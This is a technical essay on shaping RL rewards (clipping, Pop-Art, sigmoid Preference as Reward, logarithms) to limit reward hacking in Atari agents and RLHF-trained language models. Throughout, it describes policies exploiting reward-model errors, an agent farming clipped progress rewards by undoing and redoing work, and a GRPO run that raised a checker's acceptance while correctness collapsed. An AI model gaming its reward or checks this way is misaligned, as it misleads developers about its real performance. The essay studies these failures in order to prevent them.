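The DQN researchers wanted to use one learning rate for all games. A DQN agent learns to predict its total future reward and corrects its network by an amount that depends on the size of each mistake. High scores range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023). A learning rate that suits Surround would cause enormous corrections in Video Pinball. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, show that doubling the predicted quantities quadruples the corrections to the lower layers of the network.

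The 2013 paper warned that clipping might hurt performance, since the agent could no longer tell large rewards from small ones. If every non-zero reward in a game is at least 1, the clipped rewards add up to the number of times the agent scored, so an agent that maximises this sum maximises how often it scores, whatever the points are worth. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost up to 1,600, according to van Hasselt and colleagues. Suppose an agent could eat two pellets in the time it takes to catch a 1,600-point ghost. The pellets are worth only 50 points, but after clipping they earn 2 and the ghost earns 1. Dann and Thangarajah (2021) point out in *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* that in Bowling, a strike earns no more after clipping than knocking down a single pin.

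*Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) still trains its Atari agents on rewards of −1, 0 and 1 but reports their raw game scores. Researchers judge the agents by the raw score, so the raw score is the true value V, and the reward has no error before clipping. Atari experiments with and without clipping therefore measure how much clipping reduces V when there is no hack to remove.

### Training on the raw scores

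To remove the clip, van Hasselt and colleagues needed another way to keep the corrections to a manageable size. Their method, Pop-Art, keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the quantities the network must predict, then subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation before each correction. Whenever these statistics change, Pop-Art also adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions in the original units stay the same. The rewards keep their proportions, so a 1,600-point ghost is still worth 64 pellets.

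"Learning values across many orders of magnitude" (van Hasselt et al., 2016) trained a Double DQN agent on each of 57 Atari games with clipped rewards, with raw rewards, and with raw rewards plus Pop-Art. Across 95% of the games, the typical gradient size varied by more than six orders of magnitude with raw rewards, almost four with clipping, and less than two with Pop-Art. With raw rewards, no single learning rate could suit every game, because the updates would be far too small in some or far too large in others.

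After 200 million frames of training, the best agent for each game played 100 episodes of up to 30 minutes. The Pop-Art agent did at least as well as the clipped one on 32 of the 57 games. On a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%, the median difference was only 0.4% in favour of Pop-Art, but the mean difference was 34%, because scores changed a lot in a few games. In Ms. Pac-Man the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts. In Frostbite its score rose from below half the human score to nearly human level. Scores in Video Pinball and Star Gunner fell substantially.

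In the Atari game Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent learned from the correct, unclipped reward but scored less than the clipped agent. It learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and moves the game to the next level. The clipped agent shot at anything that moved, which was safer and scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to short planning horizons, since both agents discounted future rewards so steeply that only the next dozen or so seconds counted. Clipping distorted the reward in a way that compensated for the short horizon.

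Clipping matters more when a single agent has to learn all the games. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) trained one network on all 57 games at once, with and without clipping. The baseline was IMPALA, a system that learns from many copies of the games in parallel. The table gives the median score across games as a percentage of the human score, for episodes with random starts.

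| Agent | Trained on clipped rewards | Trained on raw rewards |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 59.7% | 0.3% |
| IMPALA with Pop-Art | 110.7% | 107.0% |

Without clipping or Pop-Art, the agent learned nothing on at least half the games. With Pop-Art, clipping made little difference to the median score. Clipping alone did not equalise the games well, since Pop-Art nearly doubled the score even on clipped rewards. Some games give a reward at almost every step and others very rarely, so their totals still differ after clipping, and the games with frequent rewards dominate training. Hessel and colleagues also tried giving the baseline a separate prediction output for each game, as Pop-Art needs, but without the rescaling. This did slightly worse than the plain baseline, so the gain came from the rescaling and not from the larger network.

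Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) later compared clipping, Pop-Art and raw rewards in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, training a separate agent for each game with eight random seeds per game. Clipping had a significant edge over Pop-Art overall, and both did far better than raw rewards. Pop-Art still scored much higher on several games, including Centipede, where the clipped agent had settled on a poor strategy. Hessel and colleagues suggest that the frequency of rewards is a very good objective in many Atari games, and that clipping also changes how an agent explores and how much risk it takes.

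Kwa and colleagues cite Atari clipping as a case where developers can change the reward "without adverse effects". The averages roughly support them, since clipping came out about level in 2016 and ahead in 2019, but results on individual games do not. Pitfall and Skiing are also counterexamples, according to *First return, then explore* (2020), because the relative size of their rewards indicates which actions matter. That paper multiplied all of a game's rewards by one constant instead of clipping them. Kwa and colleagues also offer Atari as an example of a reward that differs from what the designers really want, but it is a poor example because the designers want a high score. In *Return-based Scaling*, Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021) object to clipping because it changes the problem and can put the best policy out of reach.

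Rescaling is the better tool for developers who only want stable training, but it does nothing against hacks. Dividing the rewards in the three-output example by 10 gives 0, 0.3 and 3, and the hack's lead over the good answer is still nine times the good answer's lead over the ordinary one. Only a nonlinear transform can reduce that ratio.

### Limits per step and per episode

Atari agents receive a reward at every step, and the clip applies to each reward separately, so the total can still be very large. If every reward lies between −1 and 1, the discounted total is at most 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, the weight on a reward that arrives one step later. For γ = 0.99, this maximum is 100. With no discounting, the maximum is the number of steps. Van Hasselt and colleagues' evaluation episodes lasted up to 108,000 frames, so an agent that acts on every fourth frame, as is usual,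 could collect 27,000 rewards of 1.

A per-step limit can even create a hack. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for finishing a task, which ends the episode, or 0.1 points per step for a trivial action it can repeat until time runs out. If the limit lowers the reward for finishing but not for the trivial action, the agent may earn more by repeating the action than by finishing the task.

| Strategy | Raw total | Limit of 1 per step | Limit of 10 per episode |
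|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the task | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Repeat the action for 50 steps | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Repeat the action for 200 steps | 20 | 20 | 10 |

In a 50-step episode, the agent earns more raw reward by finishing than by never finishing. The per-step limit cuts the reward for finishing to a tenth and leaves the small rewards unchanged, so the agent earns more by never finishing. With the episode limit, finishing still earns more at 50 steps. At 200 steps, finishing earns less than never finishing under the raw reward, and the episode limit makes the two equal.

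A per-step limit also does not make the total light-tailed. If an agent earns 1 point per step and episode lengths are heavy-tailed, the total is heavy-tailed too, and a KL penalty fails as it did in the first section. Capping episodes at T steps bounds the total by T × c, but this bound is very loose when T = 27,000.

Clipping rewards for progress can let an agent gain reward by repeatedly undoing and redoing its work. Suppose developers measure how complete a task is on a scale from 0 to 1 and reward each step by the change. These rewards add up to the final progress minus the initial progress, whatever route the agent took, so undoing work and redoing it adds nothing to the total. But if the developers clip each change to between −0.3 and 0.3, an agent at 0.9 that destroys all its work in one step loses only 0.3 instead of 0.9. Rebuilding it in three steps of 0.3 earns 0.9. The agent is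 back at 0.9 with a net gain of 0.6, and it can repeat this every four steps.

*Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures how often language-model agents meet this situation under a step limit of 0.3. Across 57,600 episodes of ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks in text, an agent broke and then repaired a task condition in 1.2% to 1.5% of episodes. The excess credit from clipping made up 1.1% to 1.4% of all positive credit. On average, clipping removed slightly more credit than it added, because it also cut large steps forward. So these agents had not learned to farm the clipped reward. The paper does not claim that the reward is immune to farming, and agents with 1.5 billion parameters trained for 150 steps are a weak test of that.

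Developers can enforce an episode limit and still give rewards step by step. Let S be the running total of raw rewards. At each step, the agent receives min(S, c) after the step minus min(S, c) before it. If S starts at zero, these rewards add up to min(S, c) at the end of the episode. In the progress example, the cycle of destroying and rebuilding earns nothing under this rule. The agent must be able to observe S, because otherwise the same action would earn different rewards for reasons the agent can't detect. The agent also has no incentive to continue once S reaches c. A chatbot that receives a single score for a complete answer doesn't need this rule, because a limit on the score already covers the whole episode.

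### Choosing the limit

In the three-output example, a limit of c = 10 is too high for any β to make the good answer the most common output. The rewards are 0 for the ordinary answer, 3 for the good one and 10 for the hack. As with a limit of 3, the good answer is more common than the ordinary one only when β is below 0.653. But the hack's reward is now 7 points higher than the good answer's, so the good answer is more common than the hack only when β is above 7/9.210, or 0.760. The good answer's share is largest at β = 0.77, where the policy produces the ordinary answer 52.0% of the time, the good answer 25.6% and the hack 22.3%. At β = 0.5, the hack makes up 99% of the outputs.

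| Limit c | Reward of good answer | Reward of hack | β for which the good answer is most common | Largest share of good answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | every β below 0.218 | approaches 99.99% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | every β below 0.653 | approaches 99.99% |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 0.217 to 0.653 | 95.3% |
| 10 | 3 | 10 | none | 25.6% |
| No limit | 3 | 30 | none | 2.8% |

The highest suitable limit is about 9. Above it, the hack's lead over the good answer is more than twice the good answer's lead over the ordinary one, the condition for failure in the previous section. A limit somewhat too high is still much better than none, and it narrows the choice of β.

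A limit of 1 does harm only when some outputs are adequate without being good. The table has no such outputs. The good answer and the hack both score 1, and a β one third as large gives the same policy as a limit of 3. If the example also includes an adequate answer with U = 1, V = 1 and a base probability of 0.05, taken from the ordinary answer's share, then with c = 1 it ties with the good answer and stays five times as common at every β. As β goes to zero, the policy gives the adequate answer 83% of the time and the good one 17%, and mean true value rises no higher than 1.33. With c = 3 and β = 0.25, the good answer makes up 99.8% of outputs and mean true value is almost 3.

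The limit c also determines how far the best policy can move from the base policy. As β goes to zero, the best policy keeps only outputs that score at least c, and its KL divergence from the base policy approaches log(1/p), where p is the base policy's probability of scoring at least c. In the original example, c = 3 gives p = 0.010001 and a divergence of at most about 4.6 nats, while c = 10 allows up to 13.8. Setting c at the 99th percentile of base-policy scores therefore caps the divergence at about 4.6 nats. Real training may not reach the best policy and may settle on a few of the outputs tied at the limit, whose true value can be poor.

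One simple way to set the limit c is to draw n outputs from the base policy and use the highest score among them. In the original three-output example, 100 draws include no good answer 37% of the time. The limit is then 0, every output earns the same reward, and the policy learns nothing. With 1,000 draws, the chance of missing the good answer is about 0.004% and the chance of drawing the hack is 0.1%. With a million draws, the hack appears 63% of the time and sets the limit at 30. The sample therefore has to be large enough to include good outputs but small enough to exclude hacks, and developers don't know beforehand how often the base policy produces either.

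Percentiles vary less from sample to sample than the highest score does. For the Pareto distribution used earlier, whose tail falls as 1/x², the 99th percentile is 10, while the highest of 1,000 draws exceeds 100 about one time in ten. But a percentile measures only how rare a score is, so someone still has to read the outputs near the limit and judge whether their scores are right. The limit should be set at the point above which there is no evidence that a higher score means a better output.

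Using one limit for all prompts recreates a version of the Atari problem. If every reward in the three-output example were 5 higher, as might happen on a prompt whose answers all score well, the policy would not change without clipping, because adding a constant to every reward leaves the tilted probabilities the same. With c = 3, however, all three outputs would earn 3, and the differences between them would be lost. Subtracting each prompt's typical base-policy score before clipping avoids this.

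The exact limit may matter little where extreme scores are rare. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested six settings, from narrow limits to no limit, on school mathematics problems, and accuracy stayed between 52% and 58%.

### When the extreme values are real

This reasoning assumes that very high scores are mostly error. For Kwa and colleagues' stock-trading agent, very high scores are real profits, and the only error comes from clipping them.

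Suppose the agent can make the same trade every day. It gains $1,000 with probability 99% and loses $500,000 with probability 1%. The expected profit is

0.99 × 1,000 − 0.01 × 500,000 = −$4,010,

so the agent should refuse. If developers clip daily profit to between −$1,000 and $1,000, the expected reward is

0.99 × 1,000 − 0.01 × 1,000 = +$980,

and the agent accepts. Over 250 trading days it loses about $1 million on average, and the chance of at least one crash is 92%. The clipped rewards meanwhile add up to an average of $245,000, so anyone who followed only the training reward would see a successful trader.

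The same clip also makes the agent turn down good trades. A trade with a 10% chance of gaining $100,000 and a 90% chance of losing $1,000 has an expected profit of $9,100, but its expected reward after clipping is −$800.

Developers can avoid the bad trade without giving up the upper limit. A one-sided clip, min(U, 1,000), leaves losses at full size, so the expected reward is −$4,010 and the agent refuses. This clip protects against catastrophic Goodhart as well as a two-sided one does, because the upper limit alone keeps Z finite. However, one crash would cause a correction hundreds of times larger than usual, which is the problem that led the Atari researchers to clip rewards. The developers would need something like Pop-Art to absorb it. With a two-sided clip, the lower limit must be below −$99,000 for the agent to refuse the trade. The good trade remains unattractive under either rule,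 because its value lies entirely in the rare large gain.

Clipping the yearly total instead of each day's profit also changes the decision. Only 8% of years have no crash, and the rest end in a large loss, so with limits of −$1,000 and $1,000 the expected reward is about −$838 and the agent refuses the trade. This works only because a crash is likely within a year. Over any period shorter than 69 days, the chance of a crash is below 50%, and the agent accepts the trade.

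A fixed limit is harder to justify when rewards compound. Dann and Thangarajah describe investing as a task with progressive rewards, in which profits and losses grow with the investor's capital. A limit that suits the first month will give every profitable day the same reward a few years later. Unclipped profits also cause trouble, because experience from the high-stakes period dominates training, even though the agent must first do well with little capital to reach that period.

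To test this, Dann and Thangarajah built a game that starts as Pong and switches to Atlantis, where rewards are about 1,000 times larger, once the player has scored 10 points. An agent with Pop-Art made no meaningful progress beyond the Pong phase. The researchers think the rescaling shrank the Pong signals to almost nothing once the agent reached the large rewards. Their own method splits each reward into parts between −1 and 1 that carry weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A reward of 6.5 becomes 1, 1 and 0.875, since 1 + 2 + 4 × 0.875 = 6.5. The agent learns to predict each part separately and adds up the weighted predictions to choose an action. This agent got much further in the combined game. With 21 parts, the method can represent any reward up to a million, so the agent still responds to the full size of large rewards, and would do the same if they came from a hack.

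Developers cannot tell from profit figures alone which large values are real. A bug in a trading simulator might credit the agent with a $10 million profit that it could not make in a real market. If developers know that genuine trades never earn more than $100,000, a limit at that figure removes 99% of the false profit and none of the real profit. The bug's trade then gets the same reward as the best genuine trade, and the KL penalty favours whichever of the two the base policy makes more often.

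## Sigmoid rewards

A hard clip depends heavily on where developers put the limit. A sigmoid flattens high scores gradually instead. The function is

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

It rises from 0 to 1 and is steepest at x = 0, where it equals one half. In its most useful form developers subtract a reference score first, so that the policy trains on

σ(r − r_ref),

where r is the reward model's score for the output (the raw U of earlier sections) and r_ref is its score for a reference output to the same prompt, usually one from the base policy.

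### The reward as a chance of winning

The same formula already sits inside most reward models. They learn from pairs of answers in which a person preferred one, and they usually do so through the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It sets the probability that output y beats output y′ at

exp(r) / (exp(r) + exp(r′)),

where r and r′ are the two scores. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r) gives 1/(1 + exp(−(r − r′))), which is σ(r − r′). In the standard objective, which *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) sets out, training adjusts the scores to make the observed human choices as probable as possible. If y′ is the reference output, σ(r − r_ref) is therefore the reward model's own probability that the new output beats the reference. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward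 Hacking in RLHF*, call this reward Preference as Reward, or PAR.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two outputs' scores is the log-odds that the first is preferred to the second. In the three-output example, the ordinary answer is the natural reference because the base policy gives it 99% of the time.

| Output | r − r_ref | Odds of beating the reference | σ(r − r_ref) | Slope of σ at this point |
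|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Good | 3 | 20 to 1 | 0.953 | 0.045 |
| Hack | 30 | 10.7 trillion to 1 | 1 − 0.00000000000009 | 0.00000000000009 |

The sigmoid preserves the order but changes the gaps. The hack's lead over the good answer falls from 27 points to 0.047, and the good answer's lead over the ordinary one falls from 3 points to 0.453. The raw lead of 27 was never a credible measure of preference, because a score that high comes from extrapolation, and no set of human comparisons could support odds of trillions to one.

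Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds σ(x) to exactly 1 once x exceeds about 17, so the sigmoid can fail to preserve the order of large scores. A hack that scores 20 points above the reference earns the same reward as one that scores 30 points above it. This is harmless for KL-penalised training, because the lost difference in reward would have had almost no effect.

The win probability is the reward model's estimate, so a reward of 0.95 is accurate only if people would prefer such outputs about 95% of the time. If the reward model overrates an output, the sigmoid limits how much reward the error can add but does not correct it. The Bayesian paper makes the related objection that the usual reward model is overconfident, because a single fixed score cannot express uncertainty about human preferences. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* likewise describes the learned reward as an "uncalibrated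 scalar".

### Why the reference matters

A sigmoid without a reference has the same weakness as a single clipping limit for all prompts. The scores in the example might all shift up or down by 5 points on an easier or harder prompt.

| Raw scores (ordinary, good, hack) | After σ with no reference | Hack's lead over good, divided by good's lead over ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 30 | 0.5, 0.953, 1 | 0.10 |
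| 5, 8, 35 | 0.9933, 0.9997, 1 | 0.05 |
| −5, −2, 25 | 0.0067, 0.119, 1 | 7.8 |

In the second row the good answer leads the ordinary one by only 0.006, so β would have to be about 70 times smaller to produce the same preference. At a β that suits the first row, the policy would learn almost nothing on this prompt. The third row is worse because both honest answers sit on the flat lower part of the curve and the hack sits at the top. The ratio is far above the limit of about 2 found earlier, and the bounded reward fails about as badly as the raw one. Subtracting r_ref makes the other two rows the same as the first.

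Fu and colleagues found the same in training: sigmoid-like functions of the centred score gave higher win rates than the same functions of the raw score. They average over M reference outputs,

reward = (1/M) · Σ σ(r − r_ref,m),

with M = 10 by default. Runs with 1 to 10 references behaved much alike, while a sigmoid with none did significantly worse. Averaging does protect against a freak reference. If the only reference in the example happened to be the hack, the good and ordinary answers would both score almost 0 and the policy would get no signal to prefer either. If the hack were one of ten references, the three outputs would score 0.45, 0.86 and 0.95, which is hardly different from before. With a base rate of one in a million, though, neither event is likely.

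### Preference as Reward against seven rivals

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small open language model from Google, with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. They first fine-tuned the model for two epochs on the preferred answers in a dialogue dataset, then used it as the base policy and the source of the reference outputs. The reward model was another copy of Gemma2-2B with a linear layer that outputs a score. For the main results they used about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback-Binarized, and they repeated the training on about 43,000 from HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations in which people sought help. The KL coefficient was 0.005. Before applying any transform, they subtracted 0.01 points for every token over 300 in an answer.

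The researchers evaluated the policy ten times per epoch on up to 256 test prompts. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger language model, compared each answer with the fine-tuned model's answer twice, reversing the order the second time. The win rate is therefore also a proxy for true value, though a far stronger one than the reward model. In a later revision, they added GPT-5-nano as another judge.

Three of the seven rival methods change the reward model. WARM averages the weights of several reward models, ODIN trains a separate output to capture the effect of length, and Reg penalises large scores during training. The other four transform the score. Mean-std subtracts a running mean and divides by a running standard deviation. Clip limits the score to within one running standard deviation of the running mean. Min-max rescales the score to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest scores seen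 so far. LSC takes the logarithm of a centred sigmoid, and the result levels off for high scores but has no lower limit.

The win rates in the table are against the fine-tuned model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, and are adjusted for the judge's preference for longer answers. The last column uses the checkpoint with the highest win rate on the test prompts at any point in the epoch.

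| Method | After one epoch | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Unshaped reward | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| WARM | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| ODIN | 0.0% | 69.0% |
| Reg | 0.0% | 69.4% |
| Mean-std | 0.03% | 69.9% |
| Clip (running) | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Min-max | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| LSC (log-sigmoid) | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| PAR (sigmoid) | 70.8% | 69.4% |

Training had ruined the models with win rates near zero. When asked for a slide presentation on chip design in aerospace and defence, the policy trained on unshaped rewards wrote about "enchanting architectural mosaics" and "celestial gardens". When asked to compare the price of a Caribbean trip with one to Las Vegas, it praised the beaches and snorkelling at length but did not discuss prices. ODIN's answers grew to four times the length of the fine-tuned model's, although ODIN was designed to remove the reward for length.

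PAR finished highest, and it also came first on MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations, with 5.06 out of 10, against 4.88 for min-max and 4.56 for the fine-tuned model. The abstract of the January 2026 version puts PAR at least 5 percentage points ahead of its competitors on AlpacaEval, but min-max is only 3.8 points behind in the table above and 4.4 points behind without the adjustment for length. When training continued to two epochs, PAR kept its win rate while min-max and WARM declined, which is better evidence for the sigmoid than the gap after one epoch.

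The last column matters more to a developer. Every method, including PPO on raw rewards, reached a win rate of about 70% at some point in the epoch, and PAR ranked seventh of the nine trained policies. PAR scored slightly lower at the checkpoint chosen as its best than at the end because the researchers chose it using other prompts, so differences of a point or two in this table mean little. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid does not improve peak performance. It widens the period in which stopping gives a good model. This helps developers who cannot tell from the reward when to stop, but adds little if they have a trusted measure of quality and check it often.

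They also compared the reward model's win probability with the judge's win rate over the course of training. For all the methods that transform the score, the two agreed well until the reward model's probability passed about 0.8, where the win rate fell suddenly. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to a score log 4, or about 1.4 points, above the reference. The sigmoid can still add up to 0.2 to the reward beyond that point, so it reduces the incentive to enter the unreliable region but does not remove it. Capping the reward at 0.8 would remove it, but the threshold would first have to be found with a trusted judge. For the methods that change the reward model, the two measures showed no useful relation.

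Fu and colleagues call reward hacking "ultimately unavoidable" with long enough training, and the three-output example is consistent with this. At their KL coefficient of 0.005, the exact best policy for a sigmoid reward gives the hack 57% of the time and the good answer 43%, though training that stops early does not reach this policy. That coefficient is just below the suitable range for the sigmoid, which starts at 0.0051.

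### Curves with the wrong shape

Fu and colleagues tested several S-shaped functions, including the sigmoid, and a function's upper limit did not determine its results. The worst was a shifted sigmoid, σ(3(x − 3)), which they call slow-grow-fast-converge. It is nearly flat around the reference and climbs steeply about 3 points above it. Although it is bounded between 0 and 1, it led to lower win rates early in training and reward hacking later.

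In the three-output example, this function gives rewards of 0.0001, 0.5 and at least 0.9999, so the hack's lead over the good answer is as large as the good answer's lead over the ordinary one. Suitable values of β run from 0.054 to 0.109, so the largest is twice the smallest. With the plain sigmoid, the largest is 19 times the smallest. With the steep curve σ(3x), which has no shift, it is about 8,000 times the smallest, because the good answer's reward is already near the maximum. But a steep curve, like a low clipping limit, hardly distinguishes an adequate answer from an excellent one. In this example, σ(3x) gives the adequate answer, at U = 1, a reward of 0.953 and the good answer 0.9999, whereas the plain sigmoid gives them 0.731 and 0.953.

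Fu and colleagues conclude that the reward should rise quickly at first and then converge gradually, because low scores are safer to optimise. They say they do not fully understand how the initial slope and the speed of convergence affect training.

### A limit that rises with the scores

The zero for Clip, which uses a running clip, looks odd because a fixed ceiling worked in the same paper. To test whether bounding the reward helps, Fu and colleagues also trained on min(r, 5.0) and found much less hacking. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 gave a similar improvement, with a higher win rate and a lower proxy reward. The KL result is weaker evidence for a bounded reward, since it shows only that less optimisation produced less hacking, whereas the ceiling tests bounding directly.

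The most likely explanation, which is an inference and not a finding of the paper, is that the running clip computes its limit from the scores of the policy it is meant to restrain. As the policy improves, the mean score rises and the limit rises with it, so there is always some reward for scoring higher than before. Fu and colleagues report that the unshaped, mean-std, clipped and log-sigmoid runs began to hack when the average proxy reward reached a threshold of about 6. A limit fixed at 5 removes the incentive to reach that threshold, but the incentive returns if the limit rises to 7.

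The three-output example shows how this could happen. Here β = 0.05, and we recompute the limits after each update from the mean and standard deviation of the scores from the base policy and all later policies, with each policy weighted equally. Each row gives the best policy under the current limits.

| Update | Upper limit (mean + one standard deviation) | Ordinary | Good | Hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
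| 1 | 0.33 | 11.9% | 88.1% | 0.009% |
| 2 | 2.84 | under 0.01% | 99.99% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 3.36 | under 0.01% | 88.6% | 11.4% |
| 4 | 7.77 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | over 99.99% |

The clip works well for the first two updates. At the third, the limit rises above 3, the good answer's score, and the hack leads again by only 0.36 points. At this β, that is enough to make the hack common, and the hack's own score of 30 then raises the limit further. If the developers had frozen the limit at 0.33, the policy would have stayed at 88% good answers indefinitely.

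Clipping at one standard deviation has two other effects that might explain the win rate of zero, though neither would obviously produce it. If scores are roughly normal, the clip removes most of the distinctions among the best sixth of the outputs, but the fixed ceiling also removes distinctions at the top. The clip also changes the reward for a given answer during training, which makes that reward harder to predict.

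The same reasoning applies to the sigmoid's reference. Fu and colleagues take their references from the fixed fine-tuned model. Replacing them with outputs from the current policy could keep the sigmoid at its steepest and stop learning from slowing down, but it can also increase hacking. In the example, with β = 0.05 and the ordinary answer as reference, the policy gives the good answer 98.8% of the time and the hack 0.03%. If the good answer becomes the reference, the ordinary answer earns 0.047, the good answer 0.5 and the hack 1, and the hack's share rises to 69%.

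Min-max also has limits that change with the scores, yet it did well for an epoch. A new record score shrinks every other difference. In the example, the ordinary and good answers earn 0 and 1 before any hack appears. Once the highest score seen is 30, the three outputs earn 0, 0.1 and 1, the raw rewards divided by 30. At a KL coefficient of 0.1, this gives the same policy as the raw reward at β = 3, in which 95% of outputs are ordinary. An extreme score therefore weakens the training instead of redirecting it, though the hack's lead over the good answer is still nine times the good answer's lead over the ordinary one. This is also an inference, but it would fit the method's decline in the second epoch, when the policy had more time to change.

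### The critic and the extreme scores

Fu and colleagues attribute much of the sigmoid's success to its effect on the critic rather than on the tilted policy. The critic is a second network that PPO trains to predict the reward that the rest of an answer will bring. PPO then makes a token more likely if the result was better than predicted and less likely if it was worse. As in a DQN agent, larger errors lead to larger corrections, so one output that earns 30 instead of a predicted 3 can dominate the critic's update. The critic's errors then affect the policy's updates. With a sigmoid the reward never exceeds 1, and in the experiments the critic's loss was visibly smoother than with raw rewards.

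Their supporting theorem bounds the variance of the return by 1/(1 − γ)², the square of the earlier limit on a discounted total. This bound is of little use here, because their January 2026 training used γ = 1, which makes it infinite, and even γ = 0.999 gives a million. A more useful bound follows from how PPO assigns the reward. Only the last token of an answer receives the shaped reward, and the other per-token terms are KL penalties. The shaped reward lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most 1/4, whatever the length of the answer. The KL penalties add their own variance, which the sigmoid does not limit.

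A second theorem concerns the policy's updates. Suppose a simulated rater compares each output with the reference and returns 1 with probability σ(r − r_ref) and 0 otherwise. Fu and colleagues prove that the sigmoid has the least variance of all rewards with the same average as this random vote. This holds because a fixed number varies less than a random one with the same mean. But the theorem covers only rewards that average exactly σ(r − r_ref), so it does not compare the sigmoid with clipping, min-max or the raw score.

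GRPO does not use a critic, and Gemma2-2B did not hack under it even on raw rewards. PAR was only slightly better than no transform, and only in the later stages. Fu and colleagues conclude that the missing critic probably made training stable. However, GRPO also standardises the rewards within each small group of outputs, which limits the effect of any extreme score, so the comparison changes two things at once. Policies trained without a critic can still hack. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports runs in which GRPO raised a pass/fail checker's acceptance rate from 69.5% to 99.4% while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

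*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) suggests that bounding the reward is not enough to stabilize a critic. With rewards of 0 or 1, a critic with an ordinary linear output still predicted values outside that range, and training became unstable when the policy's updates relied partly on the critic's predictions of later rewards. Passing the critic's output through a scaled arctangent, which keeps it inside the reward's range, made training stable. Applying a sigmoid to the reward does not bound the critic's output, so developers who want stability from a bounded reward probably need to bound both.

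*S2T-RLHF* (2026), which divides an answer's reward among its sentences and tokens, found that the critic learned more smoothly when rewards were steadier. It also found that a stricter KL constraint made every method more stable, but the methods still differed.

Three of Fu and colleagues' runs are evidence that a more stable critic is not the whole explanation. Mean-std keeps rewards on a steady scale, as a critic needs, but its win rate fell to 0.03%. The running clip kept every reward within one standard deviation of the mean, but its win rate ended at zero. The shifted sigmoid never gave a reward above 1, but the policy still hacked it. The successful transforms all give little or no extra reward for pushing the score beyond the range where it tracks quality. A stable critic probably helps PPO stay in that range for longer, but the evidence suggests that removing extreme rewards matters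 more. Fu and colleagues have no run that separates the two effects, such as one that trains the policy on raw rewards while limiting the critic's output.

### How far the results carry

The revised paper adds other base models and algorithms. Qwen3-4B-Base gained little from the sigmoid, and GRPO gained less than PPO. The researchers set the learning rate and training length separately for each combination of model and algorithm, so some of the differences may come from these settings. All the experiments used dialogue data, where the reward is a learned estimate of preference. They did not test the sigmoid on agents that earn rewards over many steps, or on rewards that are not Bradley–Terry scores. If the reward is not a Bradley–Terry score, σ(r − r_ref) can't be read as a probability and the slope of the curve is arbitrary.

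Three years earlier, Meta had done the opposite and reversed a sigmoid before training. *Llama 2* (2023) describes two reward models, for safety and for helpfulness, whose scores had already passed through a sigmoid. The training reward was the safety score if the prompt might provoke an unsafe answer or if the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Before training, Meta applied the sigmoid's inverse, the logit function log(p/(1 − p)), which turns 0.953 back into 3. It then whitened the result, shifting and rescaling it to a standard mean and spread. The stated reason was "to increase stability and balance properly with the KL penalty".

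Both teams wanted stability, one by undoing the sigmoid and the other by keeping it. Whitening fixes the typical size of the reward, so one KL coefficient suits different reward models. Meta used a coefficient of 0.01 for its two smaller models and 0.005 for its two larger ones. Like other kinds of rescaling, whitening doesn't reduce a reward hack's relative lead over other responses. Meta relied on the KL penalty to prevent hacking and reported that it helped.

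## Logarithms, roots and powers

A logarithm grows more and more slowly but, unlike a sigmoid, has no upper limit. The natural logarithm turns a score of 1,000 into 6.9 and a billion into 20.7. A large enough error can still produce an arbitrarily high reward. Whether a KL penalty can control such errors after this transformation depends on the tail of the raw reward.

### The tail of a logarithm

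Suppose the raw reward U has a Pareto distribution, with P(U > x) = x^(−a) for x ≥ 1. The logarithm of U exceeds y exactly when U exceeds e^y, so

P(log U > y) = P(U > e^y) = e^(−ay).

The tail of log U is exponential, which makes it light by the definition used so far. By the theorem of Kwa and colleagues on light tails, a policy can no longer obtain a huge mean reward at almost no KL divergence. But the exponential is the heaviest tail that counts as light, and the total Z in the tilting formula is

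Z = E[exp(log U / β)] = E[U^(1/β)] = a / (a − 1/β),

which is finite only if β is above 1/a. At or below that value Z is infinite and no best policy exists, just as with the raw reward.

With a = 2, the limit is β = 0.5. For larger β, the scores of the best policy again have a Pareto distribution, but with the smaller exponent 2 − 1/β.

| β | Tail exponent of U | Mean of log U | Share of outputs with U above 1,000 | KL divergence |
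|---|---|---|---|---|
| base policy | 2 | 0.50 | 0.0001% | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.003% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 3.00 | 10% | 3.2 |
| 0.55 | 0.18 | 5.50 | 28% | 7.6 |
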